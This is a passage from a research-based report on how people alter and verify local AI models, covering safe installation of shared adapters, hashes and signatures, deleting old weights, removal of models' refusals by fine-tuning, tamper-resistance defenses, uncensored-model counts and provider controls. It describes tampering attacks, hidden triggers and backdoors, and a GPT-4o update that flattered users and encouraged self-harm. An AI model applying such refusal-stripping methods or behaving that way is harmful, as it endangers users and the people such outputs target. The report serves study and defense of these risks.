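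Confirmed malicious models are rare in every large scan. The second row below comes from *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026).

| Scan | Models checked | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, 2026 | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | 105,000 recent uploads | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |

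The rising rate isn't good evidence of a trend, because the scans covered different formats and used different methods. They also looked for harmful code, so they don't measure how many models contain planted facts or hidden triggers.

### A safe order of work

Someone who wants to install another person's change can reduce these risks by working in this order:

1. Download the base model from the provider's own account, following a link from the provider's website instead of a search result or a trending list.
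2. Check the file's hash and, if there is one, its signature. Note the exact version and turn off automatic updates, because an uploader can add something harmful later.
3. Choose safetensors or GGUF files, leave "trust remote code" off and read the chat template. If only a pickle file is available, use PyTorch's restricted loader, which allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that it couldn't load at least one model in 15 percent of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled. If it refuses a file, look for another copy instead of switching it off.
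4. Get the change as a separate adapter and keep it separate. The base file then still matches its hash, and unloading the adapter reverses the change. With a merged model, the user can't easily tell what the uploader altered.
5. Test the model with the network disconnected, in a virtual machine or a separate user account that contains no personal files or saved passwords, and without access to tools. Loading it isn't enough, because 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models acted only when the model ran. Use the exact compressed copy that will be in service and compare it with the full-precision version.
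6. Record what changed: the hashes of the base model and the adapter, where each came from, the quantization settings, the purpose of the change and the test results. If the change removes private information, leave that information out of the record.
7. Put the model into service, and give it access to files, tools or the network only where its work requires it.

The offline test can miss a malicious program, because the program may do nothing when it can't reach the network or when other software it needs is missing. Ali and Case's tool failed to detect 37 of 84 malicious files in a standard collection, mostly because the files did nothing harmful during the test. Passing the test is therefore not a good reason to trust a pickle file from a stranger.

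A user who has already run a malicious file needs to do more than delete it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter to disconnect the computer, avoid logging into anything on it and wipe it. They should then use another device to replace every password and login token stored on the computer, since the malware could steal new passwords as well as old ones.

### What a signature proves

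A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 64-character code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The user calculates the hash of her copy with a command such as `sha256sum` on Linux, `shasum -a 256` on a Mac or `certutil -hashfile <file> SHA256` on Windows, and compares it with the one the provider published.

If the hash a user computes from a downloaded file matches the published hash, the file is the one that hash describes and was not damaged or altered on the way. A match doesn't prove who made the file, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. The user should therefore get the hash from a different place, such as the provider's own website.

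A digital signature adds proof of origin. The provider signs the file's hash with a private key that only it should have, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. This proves that the file came from the provider only if the user has the provider's real public key and nobody has stolen the private one. Many open-weight models have no signature, so the hash is often the only check available.

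Neither check shows that a model behaves well. A provider can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor, and an attacker can sign a malicious model. In one *AGENTQ* test, the same stored file behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved when the software quantized it while loading, and its hash was the same both times. Converting a model to a compressed GGUF copy changes the file, so the provider's signature no longer applies to it. If a volunteer signs the new file, the signature identifies the volunteer.

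A hash check also verifies a model file only at the time of the check. Siddiq and colleagues warn that an attacker could later replace a model in the loading software's download folder, and the software would then load the altered copy without contacting the hub. The user should therefore check the hash again if the model starts to behave differently. The section "What a provider can enforce or verify on a device it does not hold" covers hardware that checks what is running.

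### Keeping the old version or destroying it

A backup of the old weights lets the user reverse a bad change. But if the change was meant to remove someone's data, the backup still contains that data, and anyone who finds the old file can load the model and ask it for the data.

Old weights also remain in places the user didn't choose. Besides merged files and copies saved during training, there may be earlier versions in the download folder, compressed versions and files in the recycle bin. Automatic backups can copy all of these. Deleting a file from a synced folder also deletes it from other devices, but the service may keep the deleted file for weeks, and a laptop that is switched off keeps its copy until it next connects. Syncing is also a poor form of backup because it spreads bad changes to every connected device.

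Flash storage, which phones and most laptops use, makes deletion harder to confirm. When software overwrites a file, the drive usually writes the new data to different memory cells to spread wear, and erases the old cells later. Programs that overwrite a file several times were designed for magnetic disks and may never reach the old cells on flash storage. Ordinary software can't read the data left in those cells, but a specialist with the drive might recover it.

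Encryption solves much of this if it is in place before the weights reach the drive. Destroying the key later makes every leftover unreadable, and modern phones do this during a factory reset. An owner who may want to erase one adapter from a computer she keeps using can store it from the start in an encrypted folder with its own key, and keep that key out of her backups. Destroying the key also makes the backed-up and synced copies of the folder unreadable. She still has to delete any unencrypted copies, such as temporary files, separately.

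Whether to keep the old version depends on what it contains and whether someone else has a copy.

| Change | What to do with the old version |
|---|---|
| Correcting a public fact, changing the model's style or trying a compressed copy | Keep it for as long as it is useful |
| Removing something from a public base model | Delete it and keep only its hash and version number |
| Removing a client's data from a private adapter | Delete every copy as soon as the replacement works |
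| Selling or giving away the device | Erase the whole device |

For a public base model, the two aims hardly conflict. The user can download the old weights again if the change fails, and a private copy adds little risk for the person the information is about, because anyone else can get the same file. But if the provider withdraws the model, a user without a copy has no way back. Keeping one is reasonable if she depends on the model for her work and the information isn't sensitive.

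The translator's adapter is different because it may be the only model that contains her client's emails. Erasing them should take priority over keeping a way back. She loses little by deleting the old adapter, because she can recover from a mistake by going back to the base model and training a new adapter on her remaining emails. Until then, her assistant still works but has less information about her work.

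If she uses approximate unlearning instead, she needs to keep the old adapter for a while to compare results. She should turn off backups for its folder, run the baseline tests first and set a date for deleting it. The saved test answers may contain the client's details, so she should delete them too and keep only the scores. If the new adapter isn't ready by that date, she should still delete the old one and start again from the base model, because otherwise she could easily end up keeping the old one permanently.

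## What happens when users alter a model's safety behaviour

Many people download a modified model because someone has removed its refusals. Others unknowingly remove a model's refusals by training it on harmless text of their own. Removing refusals in either way is much easier than removing knowledge, and most attempts to prevent it have failed.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers add refusals late in a model's training. By then the model has learned chemistry, programming and much else from trillions of tokens of text, and refusal training leaves all of this in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

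A simplified example shows why a little more training can undo this. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99 percent of the time and with an answer 1 percent of the time. The model gives each possible start a score s, and the scores determine the odds:

$$\frac{p_{refuse}}{p_{answer}}=e^{\,s_{refuse}-s_{answer}}$$

The odds here are 99 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. Someone who wants answers only has to train away that difference, because the model already has what it needs to write the rest of the reply. The model's tendency to refuse is also general, so training it on some harmful requests usually changes how it responds to others.

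Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, but further training can restore much of it. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning techniques meant to protect open-weight models.

A separate filter on a model's input and output offers no protection on a user's own machine, because the user can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a defence can at best make this sufficiently difficult. Defences are therefore best judged by how much data, computation and skill it takes to defeat them.

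### Tampering with 21 models

For years it was hard to compare how well models resist tampering, because each research team chose its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

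Two of the nine kinds of tampering involved training the model on harmless data, to imitate users who mean no harm. One changed all the weights and the other used an adapter. Six others used harmful examples, and the last disturbed the model's activations while it ran, without changing the weights.

The team tried 40 settings for each model and each kind of tampering. They kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, fell by no more than a tenth of its original value. The limit matters because a model that loses its abilities along with its refusals is of little use to an attacker. Without the limit, they would have kept a setting for one attack that reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

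The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model, including the five with added defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Training an adapter on harmful examples gave an average score of 0.81 across the models, compared with 0.82 for training all the weights. A laptop with too little memory for full training may therefore still have enough to remove a model's refusals.

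The scores show how readily a tampered model complies, but they are a poor measure of danger because a convincing answer can still be wrong. They also depend on the grader. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an average of 0.85 across the malicious attacks, while a model trained specifically for this scoring gave it 0.76.

The extra training that turns a base model into a chat model didn't reliably help. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and the other Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions ended up more harmful than the base versions because they refused about as often after tampering but gave better answers when they complied.

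Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 30 settings for each attack instead of 40.

| Kind of tampering | Model with 8 billion weights | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful adapter, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Harmful adapter, Llama 3 Instruct | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| The attack that usually worked best, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that size protects a model. The larger models did at least as badly as the smaller ones in two of the three comparisons, even though the team searched fewer settings for them. A consumer device may be too small to train such a model, but someone can train it once on a rented server and publish the result. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes about 16 GB and can run on a 24 GB graphics card.

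### Losing refusals by accident

Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness in these tests, with little loss of general ability. Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless training, far below its score after malicious attacks. The 0.35 average overstates what an ordinary user should expect, because the team kept the most harmful of the 40 settings each time.

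A likely reason is that most fine-tuning data consists of requests followed by answers. Training on thousands of examples in which the reply always complies may make the model slightly less likely to refuse, even if none of the requests is harmful.

Fine-tuning can weaken safety much more in some models than in others. *DataShield* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. Llama 3 showed no obvious loss of safety, while Qwen2.5 became much less safe. Removing the riskiest-seeming fifth of the examples reduced the damage, but some models still ended up far less safe than before the training.

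Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on other topics.

The translator's email adapter could therefore weaken her assistant's refusals without her knowledge. This may not matter while only she uses the assistant, but it would if her children used the same laptop or she gave the model to a colleague. She can detect the loss with the comparison of harmful and harmless requests in "Testing whether the knowledge is gone", and reverse it by unloading the adapter.

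Providers can make accidental loss of safety behaviour less likely by building safety into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites studies in which models trained this way kept their safety behaviour much better during later fine-tuning than models that had safety training only at the end. Because pre-training is expensive, the paper proposes building safety in once, with a small model, and using that model to teach larger ones.

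How a provider pre-trains a model strongly affects how safe it remains after users fine-tune it. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), 43 percent of jailbreak attempts still succeeded after harmless fine-tuning when openly unsafe text had been removed from the pre-training data, and 62 percent succeeded when that text had been rewritten into safer forms. Removing everything related to unsafe outcomes brought the rate close to zero but cut general performance from 73 to 54 percent. The paper's own method, which adds regular reflections on safety to pre-training, reduced the rate to 2 percent, with general performance at 75 percent. These results concern accidental damage, and someone who wants to remove the refusals can train the model on harmful examples instead.

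### Training a model to withstand tampering

One family of defences prepares a model for tampering by simulating it during training. TAR, the best-known example, works roughly like this:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. The software measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. It changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and a second loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities.
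4. It repeats the process with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, if A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack on the weights θ, the training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{harm}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

where λ sets how much the ordinary abilities count. The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates, so the model may have no protection against a longer or different one.

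Another family of methods, which includes circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text much as RMU does. It trains the model until the activations are at right angles to their original values, rather than pushing them towards a random vector. CRL extends this idea.

The next table shows how the published TAR and CRL versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct performed in *TamperBench*. The scores in the two harmfulness columns come from different graders.

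| Version | Worst case after tampering (GPT-4o mini) | Average after malicious attacks (second grader) | General knowledge before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 0.76 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 18% |

TAR made the biggest difference, but it had already ruined much of the model's general ability. The score dropped to 18 percent partly because some answers were in the wrong format, but it rose only to 24 percent when a second model marked the answers for content. CRL left the model's abilities intact but hardly slowed a malicious attacker. It was more useful against harmless fine-tuning, where it reduced the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

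Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored under 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, which is no better than guessing, yet their average harmfulness was at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

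One objection to this test is that several of the defences were designed for weaker attacks and might need different settings for each model. The team tuned two of them against a short attack in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. Booster, which also prepares a model for harmful training, reduced harmfulness after this short attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Every tuned model still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82 after the full attack.

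Such defences might therefore help a user whose data contains a few harmful examples by mistake, but they don't stop someone who chooses the data and can keep trying. Casper and colleagues' review also found that earlier papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas even the best defences withstand only several hundred when other teams test them.

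### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't be made to reveal what it never learned, so some researchers remove dangerous material before pre-training begins. Only the provider can do this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from nothing, with and without text related to biological threats. They filtered the data in up to two stages:

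1. A program looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of the documents passed this stage and needed no further check.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts and other models had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The filter's second stage took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter omitted this stage and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents.

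The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on one version of the biological knowledge test. That version scored each possible answer separately instead of showing the model all the choices, because a model could score 46 percent on the original test just by choosing the longest answer.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly brought back the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

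Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that useful documents could stay in the training data without their few unwanted passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computation. Token filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and it withstood harmful fine-tuning about ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

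Filtering makes tampering more expensive but does not prevent it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' training attacks took about 10 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics card, and would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues report only that "these attacks" took 17 hours on two cards, and Maiwald and colleagues divide that time among four runs. If each run took the full 17 hours on both cards, it would still cost only $170.

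Maiwald and colleagues also trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. Restoring the largest model's performance cost $47 to $79. The smallest models had already recovered when the team first checked them.

O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that good training data may be harder to get than the money for computation. The texts they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, although that sum also covered the tests. Text with real instructions for a weapon could be harder to collect. The argument is weaker for viral proteins, because anyone can download their sequences from public databases. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on how hard it is to find the material that was removed.

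A phone's limited computing speed is also an obstacle to retraining. At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone 17 Pro, training a model with 3 billion weights on 305 million tokens would take about 39 days, and O'Brien and colleagues' models are more than twice that size. Removing refusals takes far fewer tokens and could finish the same day. But the training doesn't have to happen on the phone, so the phone's slow speed protects a filtered model only until someone publishes a retrained copy.

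Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences work well together, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt. An assistant that can search the web could find such passages, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little in that case.

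The evidence for filtering training data covers only particular subjects and fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models reached about 50 percent on the original test, and didn't train them to hold conversations. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, didn't work. They add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for simple tendencies such as rudeness and willingness to comply.

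Filtering training data can keep a model from learning how to enhance a virus, but it can't stop the model from writing insults, scams or sexual stories about real people, because these draw on ordinary language that every useful model has to learn. This limit matters most to people who modify a model's refusals.

### Modified models in circulation

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed recent count of the altered models that people publish. It covers Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026.

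The researchers searched Hugging Face for words people use to advertise models that don't refuse requests, and listed everything from 15 prolific uploaders. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It classified 3,471 as original models with safeguards removed, 8,164 as compressed copies of such models, several hundred as blends with other models, and 178 as datasets. About 41 percent of the entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, which is small enough to fit on many laptops and some phones when stored at 4 bits per weight.

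Uploaders published about 89 original modified models a month before the release in late 2025 of a tool that automated the modification, and about 338 a month afterwards. Making a modified model now requires very little expertise, and downloading one requires even less.

Compressed copies make these models hard to withdraw. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies, usually uploaded by someone else, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies. One was gone from Hugging Face by the time the study appeared. 10a Labs says that this account's 936 copies still exist elsewhere, but does not report how many remain.

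The study found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards. Of these, 37 percent were chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools, and 16 percent were document-processing software. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators.

The 25 percent figure describes applications, not models or people, and an application that nobody runs counts as much as a popular one. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to likes) in total, or seven each on average. The study defined "malicious" much more broadly than hacking or fraud, including content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed all other applications as "ambiguous" and had no category for legitimate use.

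No person checked GPT-5's classifications, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often they were wrong. A keyword search also misses models whose uploaders don't advertise the change, as well as models on private computers and other sites. But the total of 12,360 may include the same weights several times, because 10a Labs counted repositories. That total is less than half a percent of the 2.7 million models Hugging Face held in April 2026.

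A label also doesn't prove that a model always complies. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which found that they complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests. Downloading one carries the same risks as downloading any other model from a stranger, such as hidden triggers.

### Image models

Bengio and colleagues report that modified image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is the clearest evidence of harm from modified models. No finding links modified text models to a particular crime on a similar scale.

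An adapter works in an image generator much as it does in a language model. It can enable the generator to reproduce a drawing style or, if trained on a set of photographs, a real person's face and body. Someone can then use it to make sexual pictures of that person without her consent. A single adapter may be enough to make any number of these pictures, and anyone who downloads it can make more.

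Several of the arguments about text models don't apply to image models. The information in a chatbot's answer may already be in a chemistry textbook, but no library contains a fake nude of a particular classmate. An image model produces the harmful material itself, so its user needs no laboratory, materials or special skill. The victim can suffer serious harm even if the user shows the picture to only a few people.

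Filtering the training data helps only partly. Providers can remove abusive images, which Casper and colleagues describe as a widely accepted precaution, but a person who trains an adapter supplies the missing images. A generator may also be able to combine things it learned separately, such as adult nudity and children's faces, so a provider may have to leave out one of them entirely.

### How much risk a modified model adds

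The risk from a modified text model depends on what its user could have done without it. Much of what a small model can explain is also on the web, and people can often get models with intact safeguards to answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers given ten attempts to get around the safeguards of leading models succeeded about half the time.

Unlike these sources, a local model can adapt an answer to the user's situation and produce thousands of scam messages overnight, with no provider to report the user or close their account. For fraud and harassment, this unlimited private output probably matters more than any secret knowledge. For weapons, the quality of the answers matters more, and a fluent but wrong answer from a model small enough to run on a phone could set an attacker back.

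The best open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that such a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. With a one-year lag, open-weight models would reach a similar general level of capability in 2026, though general scores are a rough guide to specific dangers.

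Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure that danger by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. It reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such a test is more informative than counting refusals because it measures what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. But it must be repeated for each stronger model, and this result comes from the company that wanted to release the model.

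It also matters whether the person who modifies a model keeps it private or publishes it. If a novelist removes the refusals from her own copy, the risk is limited to what she and anyone else with access to her computer do with it. If she publishes it, she can't take it back or know who will use it. 10a Labs found that other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one uploader's 192 models. People who download a modified model also don't need to know how to make one.

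Altering the safety behaviour of a small text model for private use seems to add little risk in most cases. Publishing a strong model without its safeguards is much harder to defend, because a single upload could help a stranger do something harmful that they couldn't have done otherwise. The harm from sexual images of real people and children is unacceptable even if the model is small or used privately.

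### The case for user control

Some people have good reasons to change a model's refusals. Researchers are the clearest example, because they have to tamper with a safeguard to measure how well it withstands tampering. Both *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance* relied on open weights. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, let independent researchers study safety in a model close to the best available.

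Excessive refusals are another reason users alter a model's safety behaviour. A nurse may need to ask about overdoses, a security tester about malware and a novelist about how a murderer would hide a body. A model can't check who is asking, so refusal training has to balance the nurse's needs against the chance that the question comes from someone who would misuse the answer. Defences against tampering can make this worse. One that Hossain and colleagues tested made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse too much and still failed to stop determined tampering.

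More than half of the applications that 10a Labs found were chatbots or document-processing tools. This fits the idea that many people just want fewer refusals in ordinary work, but counting repositories can't show why anyone chose a model.

Privacy strengthens the case for running a model locally, and sometimes for modifying it. A person who asks about an illness, a crime committed against her or a dispute with her employer may not want a company to keep a record of the question. If the only model that answers it runs on a server, she has to choose between an answer and her privacy. The same privacy protects people who intend harm, and no technical measure on the device can easily separate them from users like her.

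Users also have reason not to depend on one company's decisions. A provider can change what a hosted model will discuss, or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues say the spread of open-weight models can therefore decentralise power. But they also describe a case where central control helped. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with copies on people's own computers.

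*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that access to powerful models contributes to research and innovation, but that developers who release them should take on matching safety duties. This division of responsibility is reasonable because only the developer can filter the training data or test the worst case before release, and after release any owner can change the model's default refusals.

Someone who only wants fewer needless refusals may not need a modified model. A novelist can explain in the prompt that she is writing fiction, or try a different model, since models vary in what they refuse. If she does install one without safeguards, she should keep it separate from any assistant that her children use or that can send messages and run programs. The person who modified it probably also removed the refusals she would have wanted to keep.

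## What a provider can enforce or verify on a device it does not hold

A provider that has removed Marta Lind's address from its master copy of a model may still have to deal with millions of copies on other people's devices. It can try to stop owners from changing those copies, request evidence of what the devices are running, or rely on the law. How well these methods work depends on whether the provider still controls something between the user and the weights.

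### Signed and encrypted weights

A signature shows where a model file came from. An operating system can also refuse to load any model file without a valid signature from the provider, so a file the owner has edited will not load. Encryption keeps the weights secret, because nobody can read the file without the key.

Apple offers encryption to developers who put their own models in apps. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) describes how it works:

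1. The developer requests a key in Xcode, Apple's programming software. Apple's server stores the key and sends the developer a copy.
2. Xcode encrypts the version of the model that goes to users.
3. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely on the device.
4. The system decrypts the model in memory, while the file in storage stays encrypted.

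According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, encrypting a model takes only one extra setting when building the app. The device needs a network connection to fetch the key the first time, but never has to fetch it again. A developer therefore can't disable an old model by withholding the key from devices that already have it.

Encryption can't fully protect a model on a device, because the device has to decrypt the model to run it and the owner controls the device. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of models in mobile apps, describes developers who took unusual care and still failed to protect their models. One app encrypted each model separately, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the researchers recovered six models from it. The paper calls some of the successful attacks not very advanced. Encryption prevents casual copying and editing, but one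 skilled person can publish the decrypted weights for everyone else.

Apple's 2020 session also covers a tool that is more useful for removals, which lets developers send new models to devices without updating the whole app. Each device controls when it downloads the new model, so the app needs a fallback. Apple's example app uses the model that came with it. A developer who uses this tool to remove Lind's address must also replace the built-in fallback, or the address could return whenever the new model isn't available.

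### Protected memory and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a device whose memory the main operating system can't read. If a model runs there, its decrypted weights stay hidden even from someone who has taken over the operating system.

Android has a related feature, the protected virtual machine. The hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system, keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from everything else. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* says this protection holds even if an attacker has compromised Android itself.

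Running a language model in protected memory can make it much slower. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier systems that ran entire models inside TrustZone, Arm's older isolation technology. These systems either used only the main processor or required major changes to the closed software that controls faster chips such as NPUs. The ASGARD system uses virtual machines instead.

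Protected memory is most useful together with remote attestation, which lets a provider check a device's software before sending it a model. It usually works like this:

1. The provider sends the device a random number, so that the device can't reuse an old reply.
2. The device's hardware calculates hashes of the software running in the protected environment. It signs them, along with the random number, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
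3. The provider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts.
4. If they match, the provider sends the model in a form that only the protected environment can decrypt.

Islet, a project for confidential computing on Android, has demonstrated a small question-answering model that reached the device through attestation and ran entirely in protected memory.

Attestation lets a provider refuse to send a model to a device that fails a check, but it doesn't give the provider control over the device. On many Android phones, the owner can unlock the startup software and install a different operating system, and the phone then fails the check. The check also excludes people who installed another system for good reasons and people whose older phones don't support it.

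Protected memory also makes a model harder to examine. Someone checking whether Lind's address is really gone can't run the retraining test without access to the weights, so she has to question the model or trust the provider. Attestation doesn't help because, like a signature, it only identifies the software.

### Adapters for a fixed base model

Providers can also let developers customise a built-in model without changing its base weights. In version 26 of Apple's operating systems, any member of its developer programme could train an adapter and test it privately, but needed special permission from Apple to release it in an app. Training required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor, and developers had to retrain the adapter for every new version of the base model.

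Apple's training toolkit included a copy of the base model that developers could run on their own computers. They had to accept Apple's terms first, so keeping the weights secret depended partly on a contract. Altering that copy would not have changed the model on anyone's phone.

Apple dropped adapters in version 27. In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer suggests using a new framework called Core AI instead. Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026) recommends Core AI for models that developers train or download themselves, and Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026) offers versions of open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Developers who want custom behaviour can now put a separate model in their app. This protects Apple's model from changes,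 but it may lead to more apps whose models have none of Apple's safeguards.

Apple uses a separate moderation model to check both the prompts sent to its own model and the answers. Developers can choose a more permissive setting, for example to let an app process emotionally intense diary entries, but the main model may still decline to respond.

On Android, apps reach Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, this service manages the model, its adapters, its updates and its safety features. In May 2024, Google still invited developers to supply their own adapters. A year later, it introduced ready-made functions for tasks such as summarising text, and InfoQ (2025) reported that each one came with its own small adapter. Developers who use these functions choose a task without training anything.

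Microsoft controls Phi Silica through Windows in a similar way. But encrypting the Windows copy of Phi Silica's replacement, Aion Instruct, would not keep the model secret, because it is also available as a free download. Microsoft can still decide which copy Windows uses.

### Open weights after release

None of these measures restricts a person who downloads open weights. She has an unencrypted file and can run it with any software she likes, without needing a key, hypervisor or system service.

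The provider can't take back a model that users have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Those copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

The provider's best opportunities to act come before release. It can filter the training data, train the model to resist tampering, and release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend giving people limited access first, so the provider can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the weights. This delays everyone else's access, and a short trial can miss problems that appear only after people start modifying the model.

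Researchers can try to work out which original model a published copy came from. This can help them trace a harmful version, but they can't examine copies that people keep private. A licence can forbid certain changes and may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it has little effect on an anonymous uploader.

### Proving that a device carried out a removal

Sometimes the provider needs the device to make a change. Suppose a photo app adjusts its model's weights to suit each user's pictures, and the provider later has to remove what the model learned from some of the original training photographs. Replacing the model would erase what it had learned from the user. The provider can't edit the personalised weights because it doesn't have them, and the user may not want to send them. If the provider sends instructions for the edit instead, the user can ignore them and claim to have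 followed them.

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used.

Proving ordinary unlearning this way would take far too long, because the proof would have to cover every training step. Training also involves random choices about which examples to use at each step, and a dishonest user can exploit these. She can choose permitted examples that change the weights in nearly the same way as the forbidden ones, then produce a valid proof for a model that still contains the unwanted information. ZK-APEX avoids both problems by using a single calculation with no random choices:

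1. **The device prepares.** It uses a sample of the user's data, such as 1,000 examples, to estimate how changes to the weights would affect the model's error on that data. It stores the result in a matrix C. It then sends the provider commitments to C and to its current weights. A commitment is a code that fixes the numbers without revealing them.
2. **The provider chooses weights to remove.** It estimates how much the error on the forget set would rise if each weight became zero, and puts the weights with the largest expected rise on a public list called a mask. It calculates this from its original model, so every device gets the same mask and nobody has to send the forget set to users.
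3. **The device applies the mask.** It sets the listed weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve the model's performance on the user's data.
4. **The device creates a proof.** It sends the provider the proof and a commitment to the new weights.
5. **The provider checks the proof.** If the proof is valid, the device applied the agreed calculation to the weights it had committed to.

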